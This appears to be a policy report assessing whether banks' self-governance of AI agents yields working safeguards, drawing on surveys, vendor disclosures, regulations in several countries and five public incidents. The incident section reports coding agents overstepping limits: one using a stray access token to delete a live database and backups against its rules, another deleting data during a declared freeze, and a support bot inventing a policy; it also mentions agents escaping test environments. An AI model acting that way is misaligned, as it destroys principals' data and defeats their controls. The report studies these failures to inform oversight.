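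In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether the members polluted less. They used federal records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 US chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic substances. Since large plants usually emit more than small ones, they estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and part of the industry. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that level to compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

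They found that firms with relatively high emissions were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than other firms, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Peer pressure among managers was apparently not enough to overcome free riding.

Companies choose whether to join, which makes these results harder to interpret. If firms joined because they expected trouble cutting their emissions, they might have done even worse outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They still found that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it.

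The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), where they estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 70%. So the programme may have worked well for one danger and badly for another, even though the members, the association and the lack of formal penalties were the same.

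This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, which gives the company good reason to use what it learns from its peers. Neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, and they may never know which plant caused it. The studies did not establish this explanation. If it is right, shared frameworks may do more to help banks prevent hijacked wire transfers, which cost the banks money, than wrongful refusals, which harm their customers.

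Penalties may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Their results suggest programmes that can expel members for breaking the rules are less likely to attract the worst performers. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied, so King and Lenox's findings may not describe the current programme.

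Unlike chemical companies, banks have examiners who visit regularly and can ask about an agent's controls, which could help even if the examiners have limited power to insist on changes. But like the early Responsible Care programme, the FS AI RMF requires no audit and has no penalty for a bank that claims to follow it but doesn't.

It would also be harder to tell whether the framework works. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a federal law made all plants report their toxic emissions each year, whether or not they had joined, but banks do not have to publish how often their agents wrongly refuse a customer.

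## Has self-governance produced working safeguards or mostly paperwork?

Most financial firms appear to have kept tight limits on what their agents can do, but far more of them have an AI policy than monitor the AI they use. There is very little evidence on whether they could stop an agent quickly. Banks don't publish their agents' error rates, so most of the evidence on their safeguards comes from surveys, in which firms describe their own controls, and from the few failures that became public.

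### What firms report about their controls

The best official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, collected answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 94% of the 105 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews.

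At least about 44% of these firms have a policy but don't monitor their AI. This may be less alarming than it looks, because the questions covered AI in general, and a firm that only uses AI to summarise documents has less to monitor. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to overstate their controls. The true share that monitors its AI could therefore be lower than half.

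Only 24% of the firms said they deeply understood their suppliers' AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important.

The evidence on shutdown is thinner. In the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. Asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill switches. American Banker reported this under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which overstates the result because a banker could choose kill switches at a bank that has them, and several respondents may work at the same bank. The answers still suggest that many bankers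 have little confidence in what would happen after an agent failed.

Deloitte's *Banking on trust* used answers from 135 senior leaders to score large banks on 41 indicators of AI governance. It put 13% of banks at the leading stage and said the other 87% could improve significantly. Deloitte sells advice on making such improvements. The indicators cover principles, policies and organisational structure as well as controls, so a bank could raise its score without making any agent safer.

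The most detailed figures on controls come from firms that had already had a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations around the world that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) sponsored the study and analysed the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the study, points out that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. It compares the results with those from the year before:

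| Share of breached organisations that reported | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| An AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
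| A security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |

Ponemon studied a different group of organisations each year, so the table does not show that any particular firm dropped its controls. The samples were also not random, and Ponemon believes they lean towards organisations with mature security programmes. Even in that group, fewer than half of the firms had any given control in the table.

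The organisations in the sample were also bad at keeping track of their AI, which matters because an organisation can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. Security incidents involving unapproved tools affected 43% of them, up from 20% a year earlier.

The evidence is strongest for access controls. Only 40% of the 602 organisations applied them to AI models and data. Among the organisations that had an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, compared with 97% in the previous year's study (IBM, 2025).

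About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related incident, and about 10 of those had proper access controls. About 241 of the 602 had access controls, so by a rough calculation, 4% of the organisations with controls had an incident, compared with 32% of those without.

The real difference is probably smaller than eightfold. "Proper" access controls may be a stricter standard than the one behind the 40% figure, and people who have just been through a breach may judge their controls more harshly. Organisations with access controls may also be more careful in general. But the gap is large enough that the controls probably do some good.

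The choice of model seems to matter less. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that it made almost no difference whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model. According to IBM, the most common causes of breaches that targeted AI were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. For the card-dispute agent, this would mean the bank should worry at least as much about the agent's login as about whose model it uses.

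### What vendors disclose about their agents

A bank that buys an agent needs to know which safeguards the agent already has before deciding which to add. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents and invited the developers to correct their findings. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. The 13 agents designed for business workflows did worst, with 69 of 104 items missing.

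Vendors were more likely to publish evidence of compliance than test results. All but five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish general frameworks but little of the evidence needed to judge the risk.

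Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, and some may show the results privately to large customers. A big bank could insist on seeing them before signing a contract, but a small retailer probably couldn't.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four agents that could run by themselves. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the dispute agent ran on such a platform with four other agents, the bank would have to stop all five, unless the bank itself could block the dispute agent's login.

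Vendors often leave the remaining safeguards to the deployer. Seven of the 13 business agents came with options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandbox. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without approval. The vendor can't foresee every use of its product, and the deployer can't inspect the model, so either could assume the other has dealt with a problem.

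### Five failures at firms that used AI

The five public cases below show what happened when someone relied on a control. All involve firms using AI in their own work. They don't include incidents in AI developers' own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the developers had set up the conditions.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in a test environment when it had a login problem. Willing (2026) explains in *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete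 a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. This written control failed, and so did the technical control, the token. According to Gizmochina, someone had created the token for a limited job such as managing web domains, but it gave nearly unlimited access. The backups were on the same volume as the database, so they were deleted with it, and the newest usable copy was about three months old.

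The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS's customers had to rebuild recent bookings from payment records, emails and calendars, and its founder, Jer Crane, later posted that the data had been recovered, according to Claw Times. Crane blamed Cursor's controls as well as Railway's permissions and backups. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," he wrote, as quoted in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

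Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. The model wrote this after Crane asked for an explanation, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) offers more useful advice, recommending that firms treat agents like employees with privileged access, put hard limits on what they can do alone, and keep backups elsewhere.

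In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but it was only an instruction, and the agent could still make changes. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the data had been restored. The company later separated test databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's instructions were.

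The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader access than expected. Amazon called this a user error and said it could have happened with any tool. It also said the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems. Excessive access caused trouble at both Amazon and PocketOS, even though Amazon has far more security staff.

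In April 2025, a year before the PocketOS deletion, some Cursor customers were being logged out when they switched computers. One wrote to ask why, and the AI support system of Cursor's maker replied that a subscription worked on only one device. No such policy existed. Customers compared notes online, and some said they had cancelled. The company apologised, refunded the customer who had written and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The system mainly wrote to people, so it barely counts as an agent, but its mistake was similar to a wrongful refusal. The company learned of the mistake because its customers were programmers who discussed the product in public. The dispute agent's customers would be much less likely to find one another.

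In July 2025, after introducing a voice bot to answer customers' calls, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, after the union had taken the dispute to a workplace tribunal, the bank admitted it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs. It apologised and reversed the cuts.

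The control that failed was the bank's own assessment of how much work this bot could take over. No one showed that the bot had given customers wrong answers or moved any money. The case is mild, but the same mistake could leave a bank with too few people to decide disputes when it has to switch off its agent.

The firms in the three coding cases recovered, and most of the damage came from hours or days of disruption. Written instructions did not stop the deletions at PocketOS or Replit, and at PocketOS and Amazon someone had more access than the job required. IBM describes these same ordinary weaknesses, although five public cases are too few to show how common they are.

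### The case that it is mostly paperwork

Documents cost banks less than controls do. A few people can write an AI policy in a month, but daily checks are an ongoing expense. Outside pressures also tend to encourage documentation. Insurers often accept answers on a form, banks score themselves against the FS AI RMF, and some certificates don't involve testing an agent. A bank that responded only to these pressures would have many records but few working safeguards.

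The British survey fits this prediction, since nearly twice as many firms reported policies as reported monitoring. The index's findings fit it too, because vendors document compliance standards far more often than tests of their agents. Other fields offer precedents. Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care signed codes of practice but did not cut their emissions faster than other firms, and few New York employers published the bias audits that a city law requires.

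IBM's figures fit less well with the idea that firms are writing documents instead of building safeguards. Among the breached organisations, 40% had access controls for AI but only 32% had a finished policy. At least 28% had neither, and the true share was probably much higher, because many of those with a policy would also have had access controls.

"Mostly paperwork" describes regulated financial firms better than firms in general. Examiners, auditors and large customers regularly ask banks for documents, so banks have them. Many other firms have not written any, and they may be less safe than a bank with a good policy and weak monitoring, because the bank's internal auditor can at least hold the business to the policy.

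A gap between policies and controls may also be temporary, because firms often write a policy first and then spend a year or two building what it describes. There is little sign of this in the breach study so far, since adoption of most controls was lower in the second year. But the two years covered different organisations, and the data end in February 2026, before the banking agencies revised their guidance.

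### The case for real safeguards

Financial firms have limited what their agents can do. Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% used agents to support people's decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. In 22% of firms, agents had some autonomy but needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only about two firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide what to trade, according to 凤凰网, which cites the Financial Times.

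Such limits cost firms money, because an agent that can only recommend a refund saves much less work than one that can pay it. A firm that cared only about appearances would therefore have little reason to impose them. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that US banks also restricted their customers' own agents in October, partly over concerns about unauthorised transactions. The banks had commercial reasons for doing so too.

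One survey found a much larger share of firms giving agents autonomy than the British survey did, probably because the two define autonomy differently. In June the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms had given them autonomy, according to the news site CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all the firms it surveyed, compared with 2% in Britain. If autonomy includes any agent that can act within set rules, the British figure rises to at least 46%, and the remaining gap is unremarkable for surveys of different firms.

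The lack of a common definition makes all these numbers hard to interpret. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to be sceptical of banks' claims about AI adoption. By contrast, *Agents of Change* (2026), from the industry group techUK, documents live uses of AI in payments, insurance, customer service and fraud detection. Both could be right, because a system can be in daily use and still have very little authority.

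Some evidence also suggests that human oversight reduces harm. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, firms with structured human oversight had 47% fewer AI-related incidents than firms whose systems were fully autonomous, according to IBS Intelligence's *Banks prioritise governance over speed in agentic AI deployments*. But fully autonomous systems usually take more actions, so they have more chances to cause incidents. If they handled twice as many cases at the same error rate, that alone would account for the difference.

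Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that some bank leaders had begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored human reviewers miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right. A survey that counts firms with a human in the loop doesn't measure how closely those reviewers pay attention.

The comparison of access controls in IBM's data is better evidence, because those controls don't depend on anyone's attention. The changes at Replit and Amazon also count in favour of self-governance, since neither company needed a regulator to tell it to separate databases or review access. But they made the changes after the harm, and a bank would prefer to find such gaps in a test.

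The main weakness of this case is that it relies on firms' own descriptions of their agents' limits. A firm that reports its agents can't make payments may have checked their logins, or it may only have a policy forbidding payments. PocketOS could have sincerely told a surveyor that its coding agent was not allowed to delete data.

### Are losses rare because few agents can cause them?

Public reports of agents losing a bank's money are scarce. A simpler explanation than the banks' controls is that few agents are in a position to lose any. In the British survey, no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

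Suppose ten firms each run an agent that can move money, and that poor controls give each agent a 5% chance of causing a serious loss in a year. The chance that none of the firms has a serious loss is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If better controls cut each agent's risk to 0.5%, the chance would be 0.995^10, or about 95%. In both cases, a year without a serious loss is more likely than not.

If the public heard about only one in five serious losses, the chance of hearing about none in a year would be about 90% with poor controls and 99% with good ones. These figures are invented, but with so few agents and so little disclosure, a year with no reported serious losses is almost no evidence of good controls.

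The known failures also point to caution, because some agents did damage where firms had given them the power to do it. Coding and office productivity agents were the most widely deployed kinds in the British survey, and coding agents often have permission to change files and run commands because they can't do much without it. Three of the five failures above involved coding agents. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified's *It took 9 seconds. Three months of data gone* (2026) counts PocketOS as at least the third major public incident in under a year, after Replit and another coding agent's deletion of live data in March 2026.

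Software start-ups may also have weaker controls than banks, which would help explain why they have more known accidents. Amazon's outage is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, since Amazon is neither small nor inexperienced. A fair test would compare banks and start-ups whose agents have the same authority, but there are no public data for that comparison.

Limiting what an agent can do is cautious, but it can also be a working safeguard. For example, a firm can give an agent that handles disputes a login that lets it read records but not pay refunds, and a tester can confirm the limit by trying to send a refund. A policy forbidding the agent to pay refunds is not a working safeguard on its own.

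A bank that has succeeded by withholding authority from its agent still hasn't learned how to run an agent with authority. It may never have needed a daily cap, an alarm or a night shift that can switch the agent off. Those controls will first be properly tested when the bank gives the agent more to do, and firms are moving in that direction. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to.

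In a 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England also wrote that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI. Its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. In the Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the committee added that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups.

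### Failures that nobody hears about

The public learned what happened at PocketOS because its founder wrote about it, and about Amazon's outage because the Financial Times found out two months later. A bank whose agent wrongly refunded $80,000 would have little reason to announce it. Its lawyers would worry about lawsuits, its security staff would not want to advertise the weakness, and $80,000 would not show up in its published accounts.

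Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they depend heavily on the press. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) is based on a single article from the magazine PC Gamer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own entry on the case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with a summary written by AI. An agent that refuses 300 valid claims a month for a year probably wouldn't appear in either database, because it would give reporters no dramatic deletion or quotable "confession" to write about.

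Even a firm's internal records can be misleading. Suppose two banks have identical dispute agents, each handling 20,000 cases a month with an error rate of 1%. One bank rechecks 50 cases a day and finds about 45 errors a quarter. The other rechecks 100 cases a quarter and finds about one. To a regulator or an insurer comparing the two incident logs, the second bank would look 45 times safer because it checks fewer cases.

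The same problem affects trends. Deloitte states that the financial industry reported more AI incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase could mean that AI caused more harm, that firms used more of it, or that they got better at noticing and reporting problems, which would be good news.

Some losses also fall on customers and merchants. Under terms that Wells Fargo introduced in November, customers are responsible for what their agents do. Colliander, citing Wired, writes that the terms affect millions of people. When a customer's agent pays the wrong person and the bank refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss. Merchants bear some of the loss when an agent sides with a dishonest claimant.

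Near misses are even harder to find. If a fraudster took over the dispute agent and the daily cap stopped the payments after a few minutes, the bank might treat it as an ordinary security alert. Other banks would learn nothing about the attack or how well the cap had worked. Evidence that safeguards work therefore goes unreported, as does evidence that they fail, and there is no reliable way to tell which goes unreported more often.

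The UK government's advisers have recommended that the industry set up voluntary sharing of AI incidents and near misses across the UK financial sector. The recommendation appears in HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published in July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Firms would still choose what to share, and those with the most embarrassing incidents would have the most reason to stay quiet unless they could report anonymously.

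### Which influences test the agent itself?

Few of the influences on banks require anyone to check an agent's behaviour, and the penalties for failing a check are mostly mild. Model-risk management goes furthest because a bank's own validators can test an agent on thousands of cases and delay its launch, but only if the bank lets them. Insurers have money at stake, but research on cyber insurance suggests that they demand real controls mainly after heavy losses.

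| Influence | Does it test the agent's behaviour? | Who verifies the result? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-risk management | Yes, if the bank chooses to extend its testing to agents | The bank's risk function, then internal audit; examiners may also ask | The bank can delay the launch or lower the agent's limits. Examiners can formally criticise it only if serious financial harm is reasonably foreseeable or it has broken the law |
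| Insurers' terms | Rarely; most insurers ask questions, and a few specialists run or require tests | The insurer, sometimes only after a claim | A higher price, an exclusion, a refused claim or a cancelled policy |
| Audits and certificates | It varies: ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it, SOC 2 tests the controls around the agent, and AIUC-1 includes attacks on the agent | An outside auditor that the audited firm chooses and pays | A critical report or no certificate, which may cost a vendor customers |
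| Industry frameworks | Not by themselves, though OWASP's and FINOS's lists can suggest tests | Usually the bank itself | Nothing, unless a contract requires the bank to follow the framework |

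## Would written rules do better?

None of the influences on US banks requires them to test a card-dispute agent. Supervisors in some other places have put more in writing. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) have issued guidelines that cover agents. The European Union has a binding law on AI, and the UK relies on general duties for firms and their executives.

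| Place | Main text | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind? | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Final, but not in effect until October 2027, and in part October 2028 | No, though MAS can hold poor observance against a firm | Yes, by name |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 on model risk | Final, but not in effect until May 2027 | Not as a statute does, though OSFI supervises firms against it | Yes, through a broad definition of a model |
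| European Union | AI Act | Partly in effect. The main duties on deployers were first due in August 2026, and the European Commission proposed a delay | Yes, with fines | Only for certain uses, such as credit scoring |
| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | In effect | Yes | Not by name, but the duties apply whatever technology a firm uses |

### Guidelines in Singapore and Canada

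MAS issued its guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. They apply to every form of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. From October 2027, MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and set a clear risk appetite, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The OCC, by contrast, tells its examiners that a bank does not need a separate risk appetite for AI.

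The controls on individual systems follow in October 2028. Fintech News Singapore reported that those in the 2025 draft included testing, monitoring, human oversight and change management. The draft also called for an accurate inventory of AI and a risk assessment of each use. A Singaporean bank would therefore be expected to list the dispute agent, test it, and have a procedure for the vendor's updates. The bank would also be accountable for third-party AI, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

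A US bank may do all of this, but its supervisors have not said they expect it to. Singapore's guidelines aren't law either, so a firm that ignores one commits no offence, but MAS can take that into account when it assesses the firm's risk. The US agencies, by contrast, promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from their April guidance.

Even so, MAS leaves the bank a lot of choice. The draft made controls proportionate to the risk, so a bank could argue for 300 test cases instead of 3,000, or for rechecking refusals every quarter instead of every day. According to the law firm Linklaters' note *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the draft is generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but many firms are likely to need major compliance work.

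MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. It has already worked with firms on a more technical proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR is meant to keep agents within set mandates in real time, because they can act faster than a person can intervene. The dispute agent's mandate might be its existing refund limits. The white paper does not require banks to adopt such limits.

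Singapore also has a voluntary framework for agents in all industries. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to make it enforceable in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). MDDI, the country's digital ministry, said in answer to another parliamentary question that many of the risks from agents extend existing ones, and that existing guidelines and regulations apply to them. US supervisors make much the same point about existing law.

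Canada has brought AI into its model-risk guidance, E-23. The earlier version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. The dispute agent's language model reads a claim and produces a decision, so the new version covers it. A Canadian bank would have to test both the language model and the fraud model whose score it reads, whereas the US guidance covers only the fraud model.

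Another law firm, Torys, notes in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) that E-23 applies to a model whether the bank built it or rented it. The bank would identify the model, rate its risk, and have someone review it before use and monitor it afterwards. OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes the guideline as principles-based and says it does not prohibit any type of model.

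A model-risk guideline doesn't fit every part of an agent. Reviewers could approve the language model without noticing that the agent's login also lets it change customers' addresses. OSFI's separate guidelines on technology and on third parties are also relevant to such permissions, and a bank would need to apply them to the agent along with the model-risk guideline.

### Binding duties in the EU and the UK

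The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the four on paper, but most of its duties on deployers apply only to uses it lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Card disputes aren't on the list. Neither is the wire-transfer agent, even though it could send $2 billion in a day, because the Act sorts AI mainly by purpose rather than by how much it can do unattended.

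By contrast, a bank that used an agent to decide loan applications would have to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the bank uses it. Before first using the agent, the bank would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Fines for breaking the deployers' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

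Older EU laws would do more to regulate the dispute agent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene. A customer could argue that refusing a $450 claim has a significant effect, though that argument would probably be less successful for a $20 claim. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025, requires banks to test their technology, keep a register of technology suppliers and report major incidents. US banks must also report serious computer incidents, but the EU's requirements are more detailed.

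UK regulators have not written a rulebook for AI. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor whether customers get them, and report the results to their boards at least once a year. The duty deals with wrongful refusals more directly than any of the AI-specific texts. A bank that measured only its agent's wrong refunds would have trouble showing that the customers it refused got a good outcome. Customers can also take a refused claim to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

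Under the senior managers regime, a named executive is responsible for each important area of a UK bank. If a bank's AI agent breaks the rules, the regulator can take action against the executive in charge unless that person took reasonable steps to prevent it. The possibility of a personal fine gives executives a good reason to check that staff have tested the agent's off switch recently. US banks have no general equivalent of this regime.

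A drawback of general duties is that nobody knows exactly what they require of an agent. In January 2026, the UK parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority publish practical guidance by the end of the year. At about the same time, US supervisors were deciding to leave agents out.

### Do firms under these regimes behave differently?

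It is too early to judge the guidelines in Singapore and Canada, since neither has taken effect. Firms may be preparing for them, but a bank that adds controls in 2026 could also be reacting to its insurer, its customers or the news.

The UK's duties are in force. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of firms gave agents broad autonomy, as one would expect if executives feared for their careers. But large US banks have also been cautious, and the survey covered only UK firms, so its results can't separate the effect of British rules from banks' general caution. Only around half of the surveyed firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, which suggests that general duties and named managers don't reliably lead firms to monitor it.

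Singapore offers some evidence that a supervisor can influence agents without issuing a rule. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that, according to MAS, firms have applied SAFR to routine payments, document reviews and materials for clients. Judging whether it made those agents safer would require data on how often the limits stopped a bad payment and how often one got through.

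A better test will be possible in a few years. Several international banks operate in both Singapore and the US. If one of them ran the same dispute agent in both countries, a researcher could compare the caps, the number of cases staff recheck and the time it takes to stop the agent. This comparison could still underestimate the effect of the guidelines, because a bank might find it cheaper to use the stricter controls everywhere.

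### The case for waiting

The US agencies left agents out because the technology is changing quickly, and Singapore's timetable gives some support to that reason. MAS published its draft in November 2025, and the last parts take effect in October 2028. A vendor that updates its agent weekly will release about 150 versions in that time, so a detailed rule about the first version could be useless for the last.

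MAS largely avoided this problem by setting expectations such as testing and monitoring, which apply to any version. Limits on an agent's authority don't depend much on the technology either. Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Banks have long capped what employees can pay out on their own, and they can set a cap for an agent without understanding how its model works.

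Waiting for the technology to settle is also risky, because a supervisor may end up writing its rule after a large loss. The Financial Stability Board warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

A more serious worry is that a rule could keep firms using a bad practice. Suppose the agencies had required in April that an employee approve every decision an agent makes. The bank would spend about 1,000 hours a month on reviews that might catch half the errors. It would have to continue them even after it found something better, possibly for a long time, since the 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years.

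A rule could regulate results, for example by requiring a bank to prove twice a year that it can stop any agent within ten minutes. A sensible rule would probably let each bank set its own limit for each agent, because the amount of money an agent can move in ten minutes varies widely. The dispute agent's normal refunds come to about $380 in that time, while a hijacked wire-transfer agent could send about $14 million. This would again rely on the bank's judgement, but it would still be better than having no rule, because an examiner could check whether the bank met the limit it had chosen.

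Banks also have to answer overlapping questions from different authorities. If a bank runs its agent in four countries, each supervisor asks 100 questions and each answer takes two hours, the bank needs 800 hours to answer them all. If the four supervisors agreed on 70 common questions and the bank could reuse its answers, it would need to write only 190, which would take 380 hours. Overlap is a good reason for supervisors to coordinate but a weaker reason for them to issue no rules, since examiners, insurers and customers ask about agents anyway. Supporters of waiting can answer that supervisors rarely coordinate so well, and that a fifth list of 100 questions would raise the total to 1,000 hours. That would hurt a small bank most, because it has fewer people to do the work.

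Financial firms support some written guidance. ASIFMA (2026), a trade group for Asian securities firms, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of MAS's draft. MAS said that respondents to its consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. Such guidance leaves firms the most freedom, so their support is weak evidence that it would change their practices much.

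### The case against silence

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, mostly from US states, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. Connecticut Daily Intel (2026) reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* that they cited recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments as evidence that the industry could not police itself. They warned in their letter that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their request with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of guidance.

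The attorneys general set out what they want from a federal law, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026):

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced people who don't have to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence
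- no federal override of state laws, and authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

These five demands concern the companies that develop AI, so Congress could enact them all without requiring a bank to cap its refunds or recheck its refusals. Public findings on incidents would still help, because a bank could learn that its agent's model had a dangerous weakness and test for it. One objection is that the escapes happened in developers' own tests, so they are poor evidence of how banks run agents.

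A stronger argument for bank rules is that careless firms have an advantage without them. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses 300 claims a month, worth $200 each on average. Customers lose $720,000 a year. Daily checks cost about $73,000 a year, and if they led the bank to prevent a fifth of these refusals, customers would get back $144,000. If the bank had to pay both amounts, it would be $217,000 a year worse off. A competitor that never checked would keep that money, and few customers could tell the two banks apart. A rule requiring both to check would remove the careless bank's advantage.

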